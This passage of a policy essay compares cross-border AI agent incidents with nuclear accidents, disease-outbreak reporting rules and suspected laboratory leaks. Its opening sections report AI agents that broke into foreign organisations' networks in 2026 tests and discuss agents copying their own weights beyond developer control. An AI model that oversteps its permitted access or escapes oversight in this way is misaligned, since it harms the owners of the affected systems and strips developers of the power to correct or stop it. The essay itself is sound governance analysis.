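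The second step is weakest for *intrusion into foreign networks*. Wind and distance limited where Chernobyl's fallout landed, but an agent that gets onto the open internet can reach a computer in Sydney as easily as one next door. Several of the 2026 incidents affected organisations abroad, including in India and Australia. Which country an agent enters may depend only on where a useful file is stored, so a minor lapse can cause a diplomatic problem while a serious one does harm only at home.

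A faulty AI model used in many countries has no good nuclear equivalent. Each country has to build its own reactors, and after 1979 each had to inspect them one by one. An AI company can offer one model to customers in dozens of countries from its own data centres, so a fault reaches all of them at once. A correction can reach them just as quickly, but the company decides when to make it. A foreign ministry that relies on the model can only ask for a correction or stop using it. Outside testing helps with frequent faults but can easily miss one that appears once in 10,000 tasks.

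Copied weights are worrying even if nobody is hurt immediately. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If a thief copies the weights, or an agent copies its own weights to outside computers, the developer can no longer switch that copy off or correct it. Nobody abroad has been hurt on the day of a theft, so officials might treat it as a burglary. But other governments would have good reason to want a warning, because the copy could later be used against them and they would have no other way of knowing it existed.

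A weakness that all developers share would be the best reason for common safety rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Tencent have all admitted that agents went beyond what the companies had intended in tests, which suggests that the problem does not lie in one company's habits. But the evidence is not fully independent, because the same Israeli firm, Irregular, was involved in the tests at both Anthropic and Google. Some of the incidents may therefore be due more to how companies set up tests than to the models. Other developers can investigate this without access to anyone's secrets by running their own models through similar tests.

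Much of the damage from an AI incident could stay in the state where it began, while other states remain exposed to the next incident. The same was true after Three Mile Island in 1979, which led to visits, safety checks and voluntary bodies. A similar response is the most likely result of a domestic AI incident, at least among friendly governments.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC could brief foreign delegations because it was a public regulator with access to the plant. Rival states may find this harder to repeat after an AI incident. The records would belong to a private company, and they may reveal how its best models work or how to break into other people's computers. Washington would be unlikely to welcome Chinese engineers to briefings at OpenAI. Rivals could still exchange a description of the fault and a way to test for it, which is most of what another developer needs.

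States would also want different things from an agreement. A country with no AI developers may buy AI systems or be harmed by one, but an escape is unlikely to start there, so it would gain from strict rules on warning and compensation and have almost no burden under them. The burden would fall on the few states that host the developers, and an agreement would achieve little without them.

### What outsiders can measure

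After Three Mile Island, several government agencies collected thousands of samples of air, water, milk and soil, and universities studied the health effects. Anyone who distrusted the plant's owner could check its claims with instruments. Radioactive material also carries traces of its origin, which helped the Swedes after the alarm at Forsmark.

An AI incident leaves much less for outsiders to measure than a reactor accident does. The victim of a break-in can see when the intruder arrived, what commands it ran and which files it took. But outsiders usually need the developer's logs to learn which model it was, what instructions it had, how it reasoned, and whether anyone at the company noticed. That is why Hugging Face could not say whose agents had attacked it. When an agent damages only its own developer, outside organisations lack even the evidence a victim would have.

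Outsiders can detect some incidents. Researchers documented what Tencent's agents did, and journalists uncovered the Google case. Hosting companies can notice unusual traffic, and intelligence services presumably look for it. But nobody knows what share of incidents these methods catch.

Logs are better evidence than fallout in one respect. A radiation monitor can't show why a reactor exploded, but an agent's written reasoning may explain what it was trying to do. That reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what drove the agent's behaviour, however. The developer also holds the logs, and can delete them, release a flattering selection, or not keep them long enough. Even people who have the evidence can misunderstand it. The operators at Three Mile Island misread their control panel while the core melted, and OpenAI's staff explained away an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging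 Face.

Cross-border harm also puts less pressure on the originating state when it is hard to detect. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, affected governments knew within days where the contamination had come from and could complain to Moscow. A government can't complain about an AI agent's intrusion if it never notices it, and if it notices but can't trace the source, it may accuse the wrong country. The originating state also has less reason to admit the incident early. Soviet leaders could expect foreign instruments to detect the radioactive cloud whatever they announced, but a government whose company has lost control of an agent may reasonably hope that nobody will find out.

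## Concealment: outbreaks and the rules for reporting them

Governments have long faced the same temptation to conceal outbreaks of infectious disease. When Peru reported an outbreak of cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) puts the loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in illness and lost work. But a government that reports an outbreak may also get help, such as vaccines and foreign experts, which it can weigh against the bans.

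The governments that impose the bans share responsibility for the concealment. Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that states have reason to conceal outbreaks because other states can't credibly promise to avoid excessive measures once they find out. A minister might sincerely promise to keep the border open when there is no outbreak, but everyone can foresee that the promise will be hard to keep once the disease is in the next country and voters are frightened.

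### When reporting pays

Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, turned this dilemma into a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the others try to infer it from what that player does. Their 2007 draft sets out a basic version without false alarms. The players are a country that may have an outbreak, its trading partners, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. The game runs in this order:

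1. WHO offers the country money for disease surveillance, and the country decides how much of its own to add.
2. A small local outbreak may occur. The more the country and WHO have spent on surveillance, the likelier the country is to detect it.
3. If the country detects an outbreak, it decides whether to report it.
4. If it reports, WHO may send medical help, and the trading partners may restrict trade.
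5. The outbreak may grow into an epidemic. Medical help makes this less likely, and trade restrictions reduce the number of deaths abroad.

The country reports only if S ≤ [p₁(0) − p₁(c)] × y. Here S is what the trade restrictions cost it, p₁(0) is the chance of an epidemic without help, and p₁(c) is the chance with an amount of help c. The deaths an epidemic would cause at home, valued in the same units as S, are y. Suppose help cuts the chance of an epidemic from 30% to 10%, and those deaths are valued at 100. The country then reports only if the restrictions cost it 20 or less.

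Deaths abroad don't appear in this condition, because the government cares only about its own people. The trading partners are equally selfish. When they set restrictions, they consider their own lost trade but ignore the other country's, so they restrict more than an impartial planner would. WHO counts deaths everywhere, but it can't credibly threaten to withhold help, because once it knows of an outbreak it will want to contain it.

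Trading partners sometimes restrict trade because they suspect an outbreak that nobody has reported. In the published model, these restrictions encourage reporting, because a country that already suffers from them has less to lose by telling the truth. In Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009), a summary for general readers, Malani and Laxminarayan therefore advise against limiting them. But restrictions based on suspicion also hurt countries that have no outbreak, which is a good reason not to adopt them as a policy.

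Better tests may not make governments more willing to report outbreaks. A more reliable test makes a report more convincing, so trading partners respond with harsher restrictions. It also makes them worry less about a country that reports nothing. Both changes make silence more attractive. Rumours are less likely to have this effect, because news stories and doctors' messages reach the outside world whatever the government decides, although they are often wrong.

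### A calculation with invented numbers

The basic model contains no penalty for a government that others catch hiding an outbreak. A simpler calculation can include one. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. A state discloses an outbreak when

D − A < p × C

where D is the cost of disclosing, A is the help it receives, p is the chance that others find out anyway, and C is the cost if they do. With D = 10, A = 2 and C = 20, disclosure costs the state 8 on balance, and silence costs it 20 × p on average. It discloses only if p exceeds 0.4. The table changes one quantity at a time:

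| Change | D | A | C | The state discloses if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Others react more mildly to an honest report | 6 | 2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Others send more help | 10 | 6 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Others punish concealment more | 10 | 2 | 40 | 0.2 |
| A better test makes others react more strongly | 14 | 2 | 20 | 0.6 |

In practice these quantities move together. Suppose other governments impose the same bans whether a state confesses or is caught, so that C is also 10. The state then stays silent unless p exceeds 0.8. It has little reason to confess unless other governments treat states that confess better than states they catch.

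Raising C is probably the hardest of these changes. By the time a cover-up comes to light, the country may be in the middle of an epidemic, and Malani and Laxminarayan's draft suggests that punishing it then would be politically unpalatable. The deciding officials must also guess p while badly wanting to believe that the outbreak will fade away. They bear D immediately but may leave C to their successors.

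### Do governments behave this way?

A late report doesn't prove concealment, because a poor country may lack the laboratories to notice an outbreak. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), Worsnop compared concealment and inability as explanations, using data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found that unwillingness to report, not just inability, led to delays. Building laboratories is therefore useful but may not be enough to prevent delays.

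Meningitis in Africa provides a more direct test, because the consequences of reporting it changed twice. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases could therefore expect trouble for its pilgrims. In 1996 an international group began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show a large enough outbreak, so reporting also brought a reward.

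Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied 54 African countries over this period. After the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by about 5 percentage points a year compared with the earlier trend. Once vaccine was available, the share rose by about 6 points a year. As the calculation above predicts, the fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. Nobody would have believed a country in the belt that claimed to have no meningitis, but countries outside it could stay silent with little risk.

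The evidence that the reward increased reporting is stronger than the evidence that the deterrent reduced it. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports to adjust for general changes in reporting, the fall after 1988 shrank and became statistically weak, while the later rise remained. WHO also introduced a standard way of reporting meningitis when the vaccine scheme began, which may explain part of the rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it, because better procedures should have increased reporting most inside the meningitis belt, and reporting rose more outside it.

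Other studies concern the chance that an outbreak will be discovered. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* linked both factors to shorter delays in reporting outbreaks. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared official WHO reports with those on ProMED-mail, an email service on which health workers and others share news of outbreaks. It linked the delay between the two to countries' civil liberties and level of development. Both results fit the idea that newspapers force governments to be honest, but neither shows it, because rich, free countries differ from others in many ways.

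### SARS and the short list

International rules on reporting disease grew out of an 1851 conference on cholera. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the bargain behind them: states agreed to notify one another of disease and to limit measures that harmed trade. Peru reported its outbreak in 1991, but its neighbours arguably did not limit their trade measures as the bargain required.

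By 2002 the International Health Regulations, WHO's version of the bargain, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so governments had no duty under them to report a new disease, however many people it killed. WHO also depended on governments for official information.

SARS, a severe form of pneumonia, was such a disease. The outbreak began in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong on 16 November 2002. Local authorities told the health ministry in Beijing about a cluster of cases that month, but China did not report to WHO until 11 February 2003, 87 days after the outbreak began. In late February an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, including a tourist from Toronto, a flight attendant from Singapore and a businessman who travelled on to Vietnam. China did not let WHO teams into Guangdong until early April. By the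 summer the disease had infected more than 8,000 people, killed more than 800 and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion.

The concealment in Beijing broke down in April 2003, when a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that the capital's hospitals had far more SARS cases than the government admitted. The leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. WHO had advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, although the old regulations gave it no clear power to do so. Many governments concluded that a list of named diseases was useless against a new one, and that WHO needed sources other than the affected country's government. They had been discussing a revision of the regulations since 1995, and after SARS they finished it in two years.

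### The regulations of 2005

The new regulations took effect in 2007 and now bind 196 states. They cover any event that could become a public health emergency of international concern. A short list of diseases remains, for which a state must always notify WHO: smallpox, polio, SARS and human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events, officials work through the flowchart in Annex 2, which WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* reproduces. It asks four questions:

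- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. Under the last question, the threat of restrictions counts as a reason to report, even though it is also the main reason states keep quiet.

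The full text of the regulations, which accompanies WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), also allows WHO to use unofficial reports. WHO must first ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information it has. If the government refuses WHO's offer to collaborate, WHO can share what it knows with other states. Countries that find imported cases should also report them within 24 hours, as far as practicable. Similar rules would have helped Sweden in April 1986, when it detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident.

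The provisions on unofficial reports and imported cases make a concealed outbreak more likely to be discovered, and WHO's offer of help gives governments more reason to disclose one. WHO also does not make early notifications generally available to other governments until it has declared an emergency, it has confirmed international spread, or one of a few other conditions is met. In theory, this lets a government ask for help before its trading partners react.

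The regulations are weaker on penalties and access. WHO can't fine a state, and it can't send a team without the state's consent. The notification deadline also starts only when officials have assessed an event, so a government can postpone it by delaying the assessment.

### Wuhan

In late December 2019, doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan were treating patients with a pneumonia they could not explain. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals. The notices leaked, and ProMED-mail reported the news that night. The next day, the commission posted a statement about 27 cases on its website, where WHO's office in China found it. WHO asked the Chinese government for verification on 1 January 2020. China reported 44 cases on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline for replying.

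WHO knew about the outbreak within weeks of the first known cases, which was much better than in 2003. Its power to act on unofficial reports worked as the drafters had hoped. The duty to notify worked less well, because WHO learned of the outbreak from a leak and a website. By the end of December officials in Wuhan had a cluster of pneumonia that was both unusual and serious, so the answer to two of the flowchart's questions was already yes.

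After that, officials could no longer hide the outbreak itself, only how dangerous it was. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by early January, but the national health authorities restricted publication. A team in Shanghai published a sequence on 11 January without official permission, and the government released its own the next day. On 14 January, according to internal documents later obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the National Health Commission privately warned provincial officials that the virus might be spreading between people. The public did not hear clear confirmation of this spread until 20 January. The regulations require a state to keep sending timely and detailed information, including laboratory results, after its first report, so these delays are harder to excuse than a slow first reply.

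Some of the delay came from honest uncertainty, since nobody can establish in a few days how a new virus spreads. But local officials also had reason to stay silent, because they feared their superiors in Beijing more than foreign trade bans. Wuhan's police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. Beijing may want to know the truth even when a city official does not want to report it because he would lose his job. A model that treats the state as a single decision-maker leaves out this conflict.

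WHO had little leverage. The Associated Press also reported that WHO officials publicly praised China's openness that January while privately complaining that it was withholding data. They presumably feared that if they criticized China openly, they would lose the access they had. These early delays have also made it much harder to settle the separate dispute over where the virus came from.

### Omicron

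South African scientists found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and their government told WHO on 24 November. They announced it publicly the next day. Within hours Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. The European Union and the United States soon introduced their own bans, against WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at detecting variants.

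The ministry had a point. Dutch health authorities later found the variant, by then named Omicron, in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. Britain lifted its restrictions on 15 December and the United States on 31 December, when Omicron was already spreading quickly in both countries. There was some reason to close borders, since the bans may have gained a few days and nobody knew in November how deadly the variant would be, but flights from the Netherlands continued.

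South Africa's decision to report is consistent with the calculation. Scientists in Botswana and Hong Kong had found the same variant, so others would have discovered it within days and silence would have gained South Africa almost nothing. Its scientists were also used to publishing their sequences. A government with a less obvious outbreak and more obedient scientists might conclude from those weeks that it is better to stay silent.

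Fear of disease is only part of the reason for such bans. WHO also advised against restrictions during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and 47 states imposed them anyway. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2016) argues that governments use them as political cover. A minister who closes the border is seen to act, and foreigners bear much of the harm. Close to a quarter of states imposed barriers against WHO's advice in 2009 and again during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. *Provoking Barriers* argues that declaring an international emergency may provoke such barriers, because the declaration frightens people and states face no penalty for ignoring WHO's advice.

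### The revisions since COVID-19

In June 2024 WHO's members amended the regulations. States that have evidence of an event but too little information to complete the flowchart "should" now keep WHO informed, where the earlier text used "may". WHO likewise "should" share information about a serious risk when a government refuses its offer to collaborate. The amendments also created a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing emergency of international concern. Most of the new text on emergency response concerns fair access to vaccines and other medical products. States must still notify WHO within 24 hours, and WHO still needs a government's consent to send a team.

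The amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. The UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* records that Britain accepted them. The United States rejected them in July 2025, the day before the deadline, arguing that they threatened American sovereignty. That objection is hard to reconcile with the text, which affirms each state's right to make its own health laws and asks for mutual assistance only within national law and available resources. WHO, which is supposed to receive warnings and pass them on, lost its most powerful member when the American withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

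WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but states can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that they missed their original May 2026 target and asked for up to another year. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

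The dispute is about what a country gets in return for disclosure. Under the planned system, states would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want to let users download sequences anonymously. Poorer countries fear that companies could then use their data and owe them nothing. Indonesia made a similar complaint in the 2000s, when it demanded access to vaccines in exchange for its bird flu samples.

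Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September delegates were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and what states must do when they detect one. He writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for poorer countries, but he too describes the talks as calm and slowly converging. The meningitis study suggests poorer countries have a strong case, because governments reported more when reporting brought them vaccine. But a slow negotiation over each sample would defeat the purpose of sharing it quickly.

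### Accidents other than outbreaks

Malani and Laxminarayan think their argument applies beyond disease, and their draft mentions companies that discover defects in their products and researchers who find errors in their own work. In each case, a dispersed group such as customers can punish disclosure by refusing to deal with whoever made it, and nobody can promise on the group's behalf that it won't. A government whose AI company has lost control of an agent faces a similar problem, because foreign customers can drop that company's products and foreign governments can ban them.

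The argument also applies to the decision to look for accidents. A government that expects to gain nothing from reporting an outbreak has less reason to pay for surveillance. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching old test runs. If another developer saw Anthropic punished as a result, it might not search its own runs, and could then truthfully say it knew of no incidents.

Other parts of the argument apply less well to AI. An outbreak that a government ignores usually grows, and infected travellers reveal it. A break-in by an AI agent may end when the test does, and the evidence may sit unread in a victim's logs until somebody deletes them. The chance of discovery can therefore fall with time, which makes waiting more attractive. Foreign help, which in an outbreak may include a vaccine, is also less useful when the developer understands its own system better than anyone abroad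 could and may need to do little more than switch the agent off.

The originating government may not know there is anything to report. Guangdong's officials at least told Beijing about their cluster in 2002, but a private developer may tell nobody. OpenAI itself was late in telling Australia about its agent's intrusion. A 24-hour reporting rule between governments would have achieved little unless a domestic law had first required OpenAI to inform Washington.

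Distrust carries over from one accident to the next. After SARS and Wuhan, foreign governments had good reason to doubt Chinese statements they could not check, including any that were true.

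## Unproven origin: suspected laboratory leaks

When an outbreak may have started in a laboratory, the government that holds the evidence is also the one under suspicion. It controls the stored samples, the staff health records and the hospital files, and it can deny foreigners access to all of them. Other states knew within days where the radiation from Chernobyl came from, but they could not establish whether a laboratory was involved in the influenza pandemic of 1977, the anthrax deaths in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 or COVID-19.

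### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mostly affects livestock. The city had a secret military installation, Compound 19. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, banned states from making or stockpiling germ weapons but allowed defensive research. The outbreak harmed nobody abroad, but it mattered to Washington because a large escape of spores from Compound 19 would suggest that Moscow was breaking the treaty.

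*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) follows the case through declassified American documents. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, which the CIA considered only one possible explanation for the rumours. By early 1980 the agency had better reports. Satellite images from spring 1979 also showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19.

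In March 1980 a committee of American intelligence agencies concluded that an accident at the installation had caused the outbreak and released more anthrax than any peaceful purpose would require. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980) reported a "high probability" that there was an active weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved, but saw too little evidence that the installation was still producing them.

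The United States raised the matter in Moscow on 17 March, four days before the end of the first conference to review the BWC. Ralph Earle, head of the American arms control agency, briefed leading members of Congress while Washington waited for an answer. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Earle, 1980) records Senator Frank Church's warning that, after the press reports, the Soviets would probably suspect a deliberate American plot. Representative Clement Zablocki wanted the allies to take the lead, because Moscow now distrusted anything of this kind from Washington.

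The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) records the Soviet reply, which confirmed an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk but blamed infected meat that traders had sold without veterinary checks. The reply called the American question a "clearly invented pretext" to cast doubt on the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet official who delivered it also complained that the ambassador's remarks of 17 March had appeared in the press within 24 hours. He had some grounds for complaint, since a State Department spokesman had publicly announced "disturbing indications" of a treaty breach. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* presented the episode as an example of the Carter administration's habit of overreacting.

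The meat story was plausible because anthrax was endemic in the region and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its evidence, and he doubted the accusation, partly because an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The US government was also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. That charge proved unsubstantiated, which hurt the agencies' credibility.

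Meselson tried to bring Soviet scientists to the United States in 1983. He told the U.S. Embassy in Moscow that the plan had looked promising until a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The scientists came in 1988 with examples of their autopsy data. Meselson found the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible", and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

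Meselson changed his mind after 1992. In February of that year Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the outbreak, told President Bush that an accident at a military installation had caused it. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted this. Meselson's team visited the city that June and again in 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran from the installation to the southern edge of the city, parallel to the wind shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died further along the same line. Preserved autopsy material showed that people had inhaled the spores, which contaminated meat would not explain. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace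 a filter in a vent.

These findings settled where the anthrax came from but not how much had escaped. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, an amount that defensive research could explain. American analysts thought that pounds must have escaped, and a Soviet defector, Ken Alibek, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The number of deaths is also uncertain. Wampler and Blanton give at least 68, but *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes reports that the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records.

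The Russian defence ministry never accepted Yeltsin's account. In 1998 one of its generals, Valentin Yevstigneyev, told a newspaper that he had used a computer to compare three explanations: an accident at the institute, a natural epidemic, and sabotage meant to compromise the institute. He said sabotage had scored highest. Part of the Russian state was still suggesting that a hostile act had caused what its own president had admitted was an accident.

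The dispute left the BWC with better procedures for consultation but no inspectors. The parties agreed in 1980 that they could call a meeting of experts to deal with a complaint, and worked out the procedure in 1986 and 1991, as The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) recounts. At the 1986 conference they also agreed to exchange information every year on subjects including high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. These exchanges, which a later United Nations document reviews, rely on each state's own reports. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to open sites to one another, but the visits stopped before any outsider had seen Russia's military laboratories. A draft inspection system failed in 2001, when the United States rejected it.

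States have since used the complaints procedure twice, in 1997 for a Cuban accusation against the United States and in 2022 for a Russian accusation about laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting produced an agreed finding. The American accusation of 1980 was correct about the source, but it produced very little that would help anyone check the next accusation.

### The influenza that nobody quarrelled over

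In December 1977 the Soviet Union told WHO about an outbreak of H1N1 influenza, a subtype that had disappeared from people twenty years earlier. Chinese laboratories had already isolated the virus in May and June, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*. It mostly infected people under 20, who had no immunity to it. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so a virus that had circulated for 27 years would have changed much more. The natural conclusion is that it was frozen for most of that time.

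The virus could have come from a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that experts at a WHO meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution with live H1N1 vaccines, because they had heard that several researchers outside Western Europe planned to develop them. Their warning concerned a different strain, so it is suggestive at most. The virologist Peter Palese later wrote that a senior Chinese colleague had attributed the pandemic to vaccine trials on several thousand military recruits in the Far East. Palese's account is second-hand, though his source was in a position to know, and no records of such trials have become public. In 1978 an article in WHO's bulletin ruled out a laboratory source, saying that the laboratories concerned had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time.

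The virus spread worldwide and, by a common estimate, killed about 700,000 people. No government demanded an inquiry or imposed a penalty, even though scientists had published the virus's resemblance to the 1950 strains by 1978.

Part of the explanation is that the pandemic did not look like a disaster. It arrived during the winter flu season, and *Adaptation of influenza viruses to human airway receptors* notes that people regarded the virus as a new seasonal strain. But Sverdlovsk killed far fewer people, none of them abroad, and still caused a dispute that lasted more than a decade. A leak there would have been evidence of a treaty violation, whereas a careless vaccine trial in 1977 would not clearly have broken any rule, and the health regulations of the time did not cover influenza.

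It was also unclear which country to accuse, and nobody with the standing to do so had much to gain. The press called the outbreak the "Russian flu", but the earliest known samples were Chinese. Influenza specialists needed samples from both the Soviet Union and China to choose the next vaccine. The United States was moving towards full diplomatic relations with China, which it established in January 1979. It had also recently embarrassed itself by vaccinating more than 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

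A smaller accident in 2005 caused even less trouble because there was nothing to dispute. An American supplier had sent laboratories in 18 countries test panels that turned out to contain H2N2, a flu subtype to which nobody born after 1968 was likely to be immune. The supplier had a list of the laboratories, and American and WHO officials told them to destroy the samples.

### COVID-19: two explanations and many gaps

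The evidence for an animal origin centres on the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Many of the first known patients lived or worked nearby, and swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. SARS also spread to people from animals. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and doctors may have missed patients with no link to the market because they were looking for people who had one.

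The case for a laboratory accident starts with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected bat coronaviruses and experimented on them in the city where the pandemic began. Al Jazeera (2026) summarises an American intelligence report which found that some of the institute's researchers may not always have taken adequate precautions. The report found no direct evidence that the institute had held the virus or a close enough ancestor before the pandemic, or that any particular accident had occurred. A leak would not require an engineered virus, since a researcher could have caught a natural one while sampling bats. Almost all the intelligence agencies thought genetic engineering unlikely, and all of them rejected the idea that the virus was a weapon.

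The most thorough international review is *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) by SAGO, a group of 27 experts appointed by WHO. According to Health Policy Watch, the group concluded that most published evidence supports an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not exclude a laboratory leak. WHO (2025) said that states had not provided much of the information needed to judge the hypotheses. The group was not unanimous. Global News reports that one member resigned and three others had their names removed from the report.

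CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* lists what WHO repeatedly asked China for and did not get: hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. These gaps do not point clearly to either a laboratory accident or the wildlife trade. A government hiding an accident would withhold the laboratory records, while one ashamed of its wildlife trade would withhold the market records, and China has not fully provided either. WHO also asked other governments, including those that had complained about Chinese secrecy, for their intelligence reports on the origin, and by June 2025 had seen none of them.

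### Australia asks for an inquiry

In January 2020 President Trump thanked China for its efforts and transparency. By the end of April, when more than 60,000 Americans had died, he said he had seen evidence that gave him a high degree of confidence that the virus came from a laboratory. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, spoke of "enormous evidence" a few days later, but neither man published any. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had already suggested in March that American soldiers might have brought the virus to Wuhan. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has sued for the records, indicates that American analysts were still weighing competing hypotheses that year.

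Australia's foreign minister called for an independent inquiry on 19 April, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, soon suggested giving investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. The Chinese ambassador told an Australian newspaper that Chinese consumers might no longer want Australian wine and beef. In May China suspended imports from four abattoirs and announced tariffs of about 80 percent on Australian barley. By the end of the year it had also obstructed trade in wine, coal, cotton, timber and lobster, each time citing a technical reason such as dumping or pests. It lifted the last of the main restrictions in late 2024.

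The day after the barley decision, WHO's members adopted a resolution calling for an impartial, independent and comprehensive evaluation of the international response. The European Union had led the drafting, and China supported the resolution. The text did not single out China, and it asked WHO to look for the animal source of the virus, which left out the possibility of a laboratory leak. China could accept an inquiry on those terms in the same week that it punished Australia, the country most closely associated with calls for one.

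WHO and China published a joint study in March 2021. According to Terra Daily, it found that the virus had most likely jumped from bats to people through another animal, and called a laboratory leak extremely unlikely. Half of the study's experts were Chinese. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international half, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had at first resisted any mention of the laboratory, then agreed on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of it. When the study was published, WHO's director-general said the assessment had not been extensive enough. WHO later proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, but China refused.

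### Washington's certainty and its agencies' doubts

The CIA said in January 2025 that a laboratory leak was the more likely origin of SARS-CoV-2. ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025) reports that the agency had "low confidence" in this judgement, which it based on a new look at existing information. President Biden's national security adviser had ordered the review, according to The Washington Times (2025), so the judgement may not have been political, although the CIA announced it two days after John Ratcliffe, who had long argued for a leak, became its director.

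According to a memo of 17 January 2025, the CIA and the Department of Energy leaned towards a research-related incident with low confidence, and the FBI did so with moderate confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments, considered natural contact with an animal more likely. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a blog post by Hart that favours the laboratory explanation, quotes the memo fairly. According to an earlier memo, from October 2023, evidence that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would strongly support a laboratory origin. Nobody had planned any specific action on the first two gaps on the council's list. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that in January 2025 officials still intended to consult a panel of outside experts.

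Political leaders expressed no such doubt. In April 2025 the White House published a web page, *Lab Leak* (2025), which claimed in its subtitle to give the true origins of COVID-19. It contained no new research and drew on a congressional committee's report from the previous December. Within two weeks the Chinese government published a white paper saying that the virus might have appeared in the United States before the outbreak in China, and that the search for its origin should move to the United States.

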